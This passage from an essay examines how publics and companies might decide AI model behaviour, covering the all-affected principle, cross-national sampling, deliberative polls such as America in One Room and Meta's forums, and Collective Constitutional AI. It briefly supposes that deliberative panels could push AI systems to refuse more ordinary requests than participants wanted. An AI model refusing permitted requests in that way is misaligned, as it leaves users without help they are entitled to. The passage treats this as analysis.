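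The survey was about morality and did not mention AI. Some Nigerians who disapprove of homosexuality might want the assistant to stay neutral, or to put the man's safety first. Some Germans might not want it to give moral verdicts at all. But a neutral answer would still disappoint anyone who thinks the man deserves a plain "no".

### Giving a say to everyone affected

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. One solution is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. By this principle, users in Lagos have as good a claim as users in Chicago to help choose how an American model behaves.

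It is hard to know whom a decision will affect before it is made. For example, a company's decision about whether its model may make telephone calls affects the people it would call only if the company allows the calls. Goodin therefore argues that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision would affect, which means giving almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Since that is impractical, he considers second-best remedies, such as limiting what a national electorate may decide or making it compensate outsiders. An AI company could similarly let voters in its home country set rules only for users there, or pay people abroad whom its rules harm.

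Applying the principle also requires a way to compare interests. A diabetic who asks an assistant about her insulin every day has more at stake than someone who receives one automated call, but giving them equal votes would ignore the difference. Being affected may not always entitle someone to a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband deeply affects the suitors she turns down, yet they have no right to vote on it.

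A preacher in Lagos may feel genuine distress that an assistant reassures a gay man in Berlin. If that distress counted as being affected, the all-affected principle would let Nigerians vote on private conversations in Germany. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, calls goals "moralistic" when people try to impose them on others regardless of those others' true interests. Excluding such goals is sensible, but the preacher could reply that saving the man from sin is in the man's true interest. To exclude the preacher's goal, a company would have to reject that view before the vote.

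### A worldwide sample

One way to apply the principle is to consult a sample of people from many countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, does this in its Global Dialogues. Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry have used the results, according to the organisation's *Democracy and AI*. OpenAI has also surveyed people in several countries about how its models should behave. Some international exercises consist of separate national ones. Meta's forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey had nearly 900 participants, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats it as five independent deliberations.

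A joint result depends heavily on how many people come from each country. Suppose a company asks only Nigerians and Germans whether homosexuality is unacceptable, and they answer as they did in the survey:

| How the company divides the sample | Share answering "unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each country | 50.5% |
| Three Nigerians for every German, close to the ratio of their populations | 73% |
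| Two Germans for every Nigerian, as might happen if Germans used the model more | 35% |

Sampling users instead of populations would favour rich countries. Anthropic found that Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. A sample drawn in proportion to use would therefore give a working-age Singaporean about 23 times the weight of a working-age Nigerian. OpenAI reports that lower-income countries are catching up in relative terms, but a sample of users would still leave out people who are not yet online, who may already depend on decisions that officials or employers make with AI.

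Online recruitment could also misrepresent opinion within a country. Evans and colleagues found that less educated adults were more likely to disapprove of nearly all the behaviours in their survey. In Mexico, for example, 70% of adults without a full secondary education thought using marijuana was wrong, compared with 39% of other adults. If less educated people are also less likely to be online, an internet panel will seem more tolerant than the country as a whole. A liberal company that liked this result still could not honestly present it as the country's opinion.

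A repressive majority in one country would have less power in a worldwide sample, but a worldwide majority may also want restrictions that a particular country rejects. The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed 33 countries and found majority support for free speech in all of them, from 54% to 88%. People were less tolerant of specific offensive statements. Its director writes in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* that in every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might, for example, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. He campaigns against such restrictions, and some respondents may have been thinking of abuse produced in large quantities rather than a single comic sketch about a bishop. But a worldwide vote could plausibly stop AI from helping a Norwegian write such a sketch, even though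 Norwegians are among the strongest supporters of free speech.

### Different settings by country

Alternatively, each country's public could choose how the model behaves for users there. Germans and Nigerians then couldn't outvote each other, and a country with few users would still decide for itself. The Nigerian sample could still leave out people without internet access, so the company would have to recruit some of them in person.

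This would leave a gay man in Lagos subject to the views of the 96%, although he may have nobody nearby he can safely ask. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes one proposal for chatbots to draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records", and another for them to leave out perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups. The second proposal would protect him better, but somebody outside the Nigerian majority would have to decide what human rights require, so Nigerians would no longer decide the most disputed question.

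Governments may also take over settings meant for the public to decide. For much of 2024, Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot could say about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law, according to an article by FIRE. The article also says that the Chinese model DeepSeek must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid subjects such as Tiananmen, even when people use it in the West. Once a company has built a separate setting for each country, each government can more easily demand control of its own.

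Moral views within a country also vary too much for each country to have a single moral setting. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of men and 20% of women in Greece considered homosexuality wrong. Opinion can also change quickly. The share of Kenyans who thought divorce was wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, so a model still following the 2013 majority would express a view that most Kenyans no longer held.

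Country-specific settings make most sense for local law, manners and practical information. On personal moral questions, letting each user choose, within minimum standards of accuracy and safety, would protect individual users better than a national vote would. Job screening and requests about biological weapons would still need common rules.

### Whether company staff are less parochial

No study has compared how AI companies' staff and voters weigh foreigners' interests, but a defender of the companies could argue that their staff are less attached to one nation than an electorate is. People from many countries may work on the same model, and they can point out rules that make no sense in their home countries. Staff influenced by effective altruism may also be used to valuing a life abroad as much as one at home.

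Where staff were born may also matter less than where they live now. An engineer who left Lagos at 18 may know less about a Nigerian clinic today than a nurse who works in one. Staff can also mistake local norms for neutral ones. According to The Future of Free Speech, the United States protects speech involving generative AI more strongly than any other country does. A refusal that seems overcautious in San Francisco might therefore seem ordinary to users elsewhere.

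Revenue can give a company a reason to favour users at home even if its staff do not. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* notes that Pinterest earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere, a ratio of about 36 to 1. If ChatGPT's advertising revenue per user had the same ratio, the 10% of users in North America would bring in about 80% of the revenue. A manager allocating the budget for medical testing would then have a strong commercial reason to choose the plan that prevents 300 injuries at home, even if she counted every person equally.

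AI companies also have duties to particular governments. An American company must obey US courts and regulators, and may depend on contracts with the US military, as Google does. If Congress ordered it to put American users first, its staff could object or resign, but the company would have to comply or fight the law in court. A worldwide assembly would not remove this problem, because the company carrying out its decisions would still have to obey American law.

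## Whether deliberation corrects public biases about AI

Most surveys that find public bias question people who have had no reason to prepare. The same people might answer differently after reading about the subject and discussing it with others who disagree. A deliberative poll tests whether they do. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

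1. A committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.
2. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, who have not yet seen the materials.
3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend. Moderators lead small, randomly formed groups through the arguments for and against each proposal.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with opposing views answers them in front of everybody.
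5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without seeing the materials or joining the discussions.

If participants in a deliberative poll change their answers more than the control group does, the event probably caused the difference. Their final answers are the choices of real people, whereas Brennan's enlightened preferences are a statistical estimate. But the poll measures only how opinions change, so researchers need a benchmark to tell whether the new opinions are more accurate.

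In the painkiller example, a briefing that gave the true number of deliberate poisonings would reduce support for a refusal from 76% to 20% if everybody believed it. An equally low false number would have the same effect if everybody believed that instead.

### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for an event called America in One Room. Another 844 served as a control group. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of them at the start. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The control group's views barely changed.

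| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Some of these effects faded later. But the researchers' article in Persuasion, *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, reports that participants voted in the 2020 presidential election overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after the event. It also says that opinion on all 26 proposals became less polarised. The original paper reports this result for people who began at 0 or 10. Some softening was likely among them because they could move in only one direction, but they softened significantly more than their counterparts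 in the control group.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) found that discussion can strengthen biases. They had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal, and the groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative city, became more conservative.

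In group polarisation, people who already lean the same way move further in that direction after talking to each other. Sunstein says this happens both because members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side and because they adjust their views to fit in with the others.

America in One Room worked against both. Every group contained a random mix of people, the briefings gave arguments for and against each proposal, and nobody had to vote in front of the group. Moderators were told to hide their opinions, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them.

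Privacy alone would probably not have kept opinions from becoming more extreme. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after they talked with like-minded people. The mix of people and arguments therefore seems a more likely explanation for the different results, although neither experiment varied one feature at a time. Information may also have little effect without discussion. Fishkin and colleagues cite deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

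Discussion can also push a group in one direction when its members were not selected for their politics. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. Juries awarded systematically higher damages than their middle member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. They also found that discussion made the awards more erratic.

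A panel on AI might have a similar problem, because "somebody could die" may always sound stronger than "a thousand people would find this useful", even when a death is very unlikely. If so, balanced panels would tend to make AI systems refuse more requests than the panel members wanted at the start.

### What happened when people discussed chatbots

The largest published test of deliberation about AI behaviour is a forum Meta held on 28 and 29 October 2023 with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. According to Chang and colleagues, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, and 1,108 others formed the control groups. Meta chose the countries and helped design the event. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts.

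Opinions changed most clearly on privacy. Before the event, 36% of American participants opposed letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations without telling them, and afterwards 52% did. Opposition rose in the other three countries too. Most people in every country were happy for a chatbot to use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history.

Many other opinions changed no more than the control group's. Chang and colleagues compare the changes on 36 questions in each of four countries. In 30 of these 144 comparisons, participants' change differed significantly from the control group's, while chance alone would produce about seven. The share of American participants who wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of the country that created them rose from 45% to 58%, but this change did not differ significantly from the control group's. Without a control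 group, it would have looked like a strong effect of deliberation.

The participants were also unusual in being willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. YouGov, the polling company that recruited them, interviewed 16,344 people, of whom about a third were interested in taking part. Only 39% of those invited did so. Weighting can make such a group match the population in age, sex and education, but it can't show how people unwilling to take part would have responded to the same arguments.

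Meta's October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It had nearly 900 participants in five other countries and 1,033 people in control groups. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants considered how proactive and personal agents should be and how humanlike they should seem.

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, explains that the company published the results of the 2023 forum so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them. This explanation does not commit Meta to following the participants' advice.

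A citizens' assembly is a similar exercise, but its members try to agree on recommendations, usually over several weekends. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss the EU's approach to AI. An assembly can give a government clear advice, but joint recommendations do not show how many members changed their minds, or whether they did so because of evidence or to reach agreement.

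### Letting a machine draft the common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model, which they called the Habermas Machine, as a mediator. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question about British politics. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one with the highest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

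The study's 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's position. They found similar results in an online assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

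The result is promising for groups that need a text most members can accept, such as a behaviour document, but it is weaker evidence that deliberation corrects bias. The researchers chose the questions, the model does not check facts, and a group can agree on a mistake as easily as on the truth. Participants also never talked directly to one another, so the study does not show what a conversation would have changed.

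Other researchers have used language models to write rules for AI itself. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2023 project called "Democratic Policy Development Using Collective Dialogues and AI". Participants read a discussion guide, exchanged views online and voted on each other's statements. A language model then turned the least divisive statements into draft policies. The organisers selected some of the drafts, experts refined them, and participants commented on the results before a final public vote. The organisers also wrote the guide and chose the experts, so they could influence the outcome at several points before the final vote.

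### Asking people without a discussion

Two AI companies have gathered public input more cheaply, by asking people for their views without bringing them together. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements by others. The researchers provided some initial statements, removed unsuitable ones, and turned the most popular into a constitution.

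About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers trained one model on each text. The two models performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's text showed less social bias in a standard test. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that public input must make a model worse, although the bias test covered only one kind of harm.

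Anthropic later added a principle from this project, on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Such a principle could help people with a stammer when a telephone assistant doesn't give them enough time to speak. In this case public input gave a minority more protection, but the company still decided which of the public's principles to keep.

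OpenAI did something similar in 2025 for *Collective alignment*. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, it made some changes and declined others. For example, it did not adopt participants' more permissive view of political content tailored to particular groups, because it worried about large-scale political targeting.

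Neither project measured people's views before and after they learned more, so neither can show that anyone corrected a mistake. High agreement between the public and the company is also hard to interpret, because both might be right or they might share a bias. When a company writes the possible answers, people cannot choose one its staff never thought of.

### Factual mistakes

The best evidence that deliberation improves people's knowledge of AI comes from Meta's 2023 forum. Chang and colleagues asked participants five factual questions before and after the forum. The table shows the share of correct answers to three of them.

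| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| How do chatbots work? | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What data do language models learn from? | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |

Most scores improved, though people were still more likely to be wrong than right on most of these questions. The briefing materials contained all the answers. Some of the learning may also have come from trying a chatbot, since the share of American participants who had used one rose from 60% to 71%.

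On questions with a single correct answer, scores rose most where "don't know" answers declined. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that participants were gaining new knowledge, not necessarily giving up false beliefs. This matters for Caplan's argument because the voters he describes are confidently wrong in the same direction, and teaching people something they had never thought about is probably easier than changing their minds.

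The changes in participants' opinions were also mixed. It is well established that chatbots can reproduce biases in their training data and can give wrong answers because the data are incomplete. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots can reproduce biases rose from 57% to 69%, but agreement that incomplete data can lead to wrong answers hardly changed in the United States and fell from 52% to 50% in Brazil.

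None of these questions tested the public's most likely systematic error about AI, which is to expect too little progress. A future forum could ask participants before and after the discussion to forecast what models will be able to do in a year, and score both sets of forecasts when the year is over.

America in One Room comes closer to testing the biases Caplan described. Republicans' support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose by 39 points, and both parties became more favourable to visas for low-skilled workers. Most of Caplan's economists would have approved of both changes. But the trade agreement excluded China, so some voters may have come to support it as a way to compete with a rival, without changing their minds about the benefits of trade.

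### Minorities

Discussion may help members of a minority if it brings the majority into contact with them. Fishkin and colleagues cite deliberative polls that examined support for more favourable treatment of Roma in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia. In another poll, in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics came to see each other as more trustworthy and open to reason.

Contact between groups depends on who takes part. America in One Room's groups had about 13 members on average, and random groups of that size often contain nobody from a small minority. The event also had no undocumented immigrants, because it recruited only registered voters. However, many participants knew undocumented immigrants personally and talked about them. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to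 40%.

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum rated proposals for chatbots to draw on the views of organisations in the user's area, with and without protection for human rights and marginalised groups. In Germany, support for the version with this protection rose from 57% to 68%, significantly more than in the control group. In the United States, support rose from 50% to 63% for the version with protection and from 33% to 41% for a version without it, but neither change differed significantly from the control group's. American participants seem to have become more favourable to chatbots using local views in general, with or without the protection.

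Some disagreements also remain after a good discussion. German men were about 20 points more willing than German women to let chatbots say things that might offend people, and the gap barely narrowed over the weekend. Women may be the target of offensive jokes more often, in which case the two groups have different interests and no briefing would remove the disagreement.

### People abroad

America in One Room offers some evidence that deliberation can make people more generous to foreigners. Besides the change on refugees, Republicans' average support for aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America rose from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 10. Democrats' support, which was already much higher, did not change significantly. This shows that people gave foreigners more weight, but without a benchmark for how much a foreigner's interests should count, it doesn't show that they had given them too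 little before.

No comparable result exists for AI. Meta's forums were held separately in each country, so participants did not have to explain their proposals to people in other countries who would also have to live with them. The closest questions were about sources of information. Relative to the control groups, Spaniards became more favourable to using the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones, while Brazilians became less favourable.

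Germans who deliberated became more favourable to chatbots relying mainly on sources from the user's own country. Their average rating rose by one point more than the control group's, the largest such change in Germany. But they had started 0.7 points below the control group, so part of the rise may have been a return to a more typical opinion. Even a real shift would not be evidence of parochial bias, because a German who wants German sources for herself may also want Nigerian sources for Nigerians.

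A forum could test for that bias by asking participants to choose between 300 injuries at home and 800 abroad, both before and after they discuss the choice. Half the groups could include people from both countries, using a video link with translation. If only the mixed groups changed their minds, contact with people from the other country would explain the change better than information would.

### Future people

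The results on future people are less clear. In America in One Room, Republican opposition to joining the Paris Agreement on climate change fell from 56% to 40%. But Democrats became less supportive of requiring zero-emission vehicles, and two-thirds of the Democrats who had supported savings bonds for newborns, which the children could not have used until they turned 18, no longer did.

Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals given the national debt. Future taxpayers will have to pay for that debt, so someone could oppose the bonds out of concern for the same children who would have received them. We therefore can't tell from the drop in support alone whether participants had become more or less short-sighted.

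In Meta's 2023 forum, most proposals concerned how chatbots should treat their current users. None involved accepting a slower or less helpful model now to prevent harm later. There is therefore no direct evidence about whether deliberation would correct the public's present bias about AI or leave it in place.

### The people who write the briefings

A company could ask the public to decide and still control much of the result through what it tells them, even if every fact it gives is true. Suppose the true number of deliberate poisonings in the painkiller example were 9, and the briefing gave that number. A participant with the same values as the designer in that example would reach a total of 40 + 10 − (5 × 9) = 5, where the 10 stands for adults' claim to the information, and would want the assistant to answer. If the briefing left out that claim and nobody in her group raised it, her total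 would be −5 and she would want the assistant to refuse.

Balanced panels do not necessarily solve this. A company might invite one expert who thinks AI will transform medicine and another who thinks it could cause a catastrophe, and sincerely believe the panel is balanced. Participants might never hear from an economist who expects modest effects, or from a benefits adviser who has seen what happens when a computer makes a mistake.

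The sponsor may also want people to like its product. Participants in Meta's forum became more positive about AI in all four countries. In the United States, for example, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through advertising campaigns. A more favourable opinion might come from better information, from using chatbots or from one-sided materials, and the change alone is not enough to tell which. But participants also became more opposed to the undisclosed use of their conversations, a practice a company might have found convenient, so the forum was not simply an advertisement.

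Lazar and Manuali prefer to judge such projects on their merits, though they note that critics might dismiss them as "democracy-washing" because large technology companies paid for many of them. Their approach is reasonable, but outsiders must be able to see the briefings, know who rejected which arguments, and compare the participants' advice with what the company did.

America in One Room had some protections that a company could copy. Experts with opposing views checked the materials, and groups wrote their own questions and could send other questions to neutral fact-checkers. A company could go further and let its critics choose half of the experts. It could also test its own influence by having staff write one briefing and critics write another, then giving each to a random half of the participants. If the two halves ended with similar views, the writers' biases would probably have made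 little difference. If their views differed widely, the company could not honestly present either result as what the public wants.
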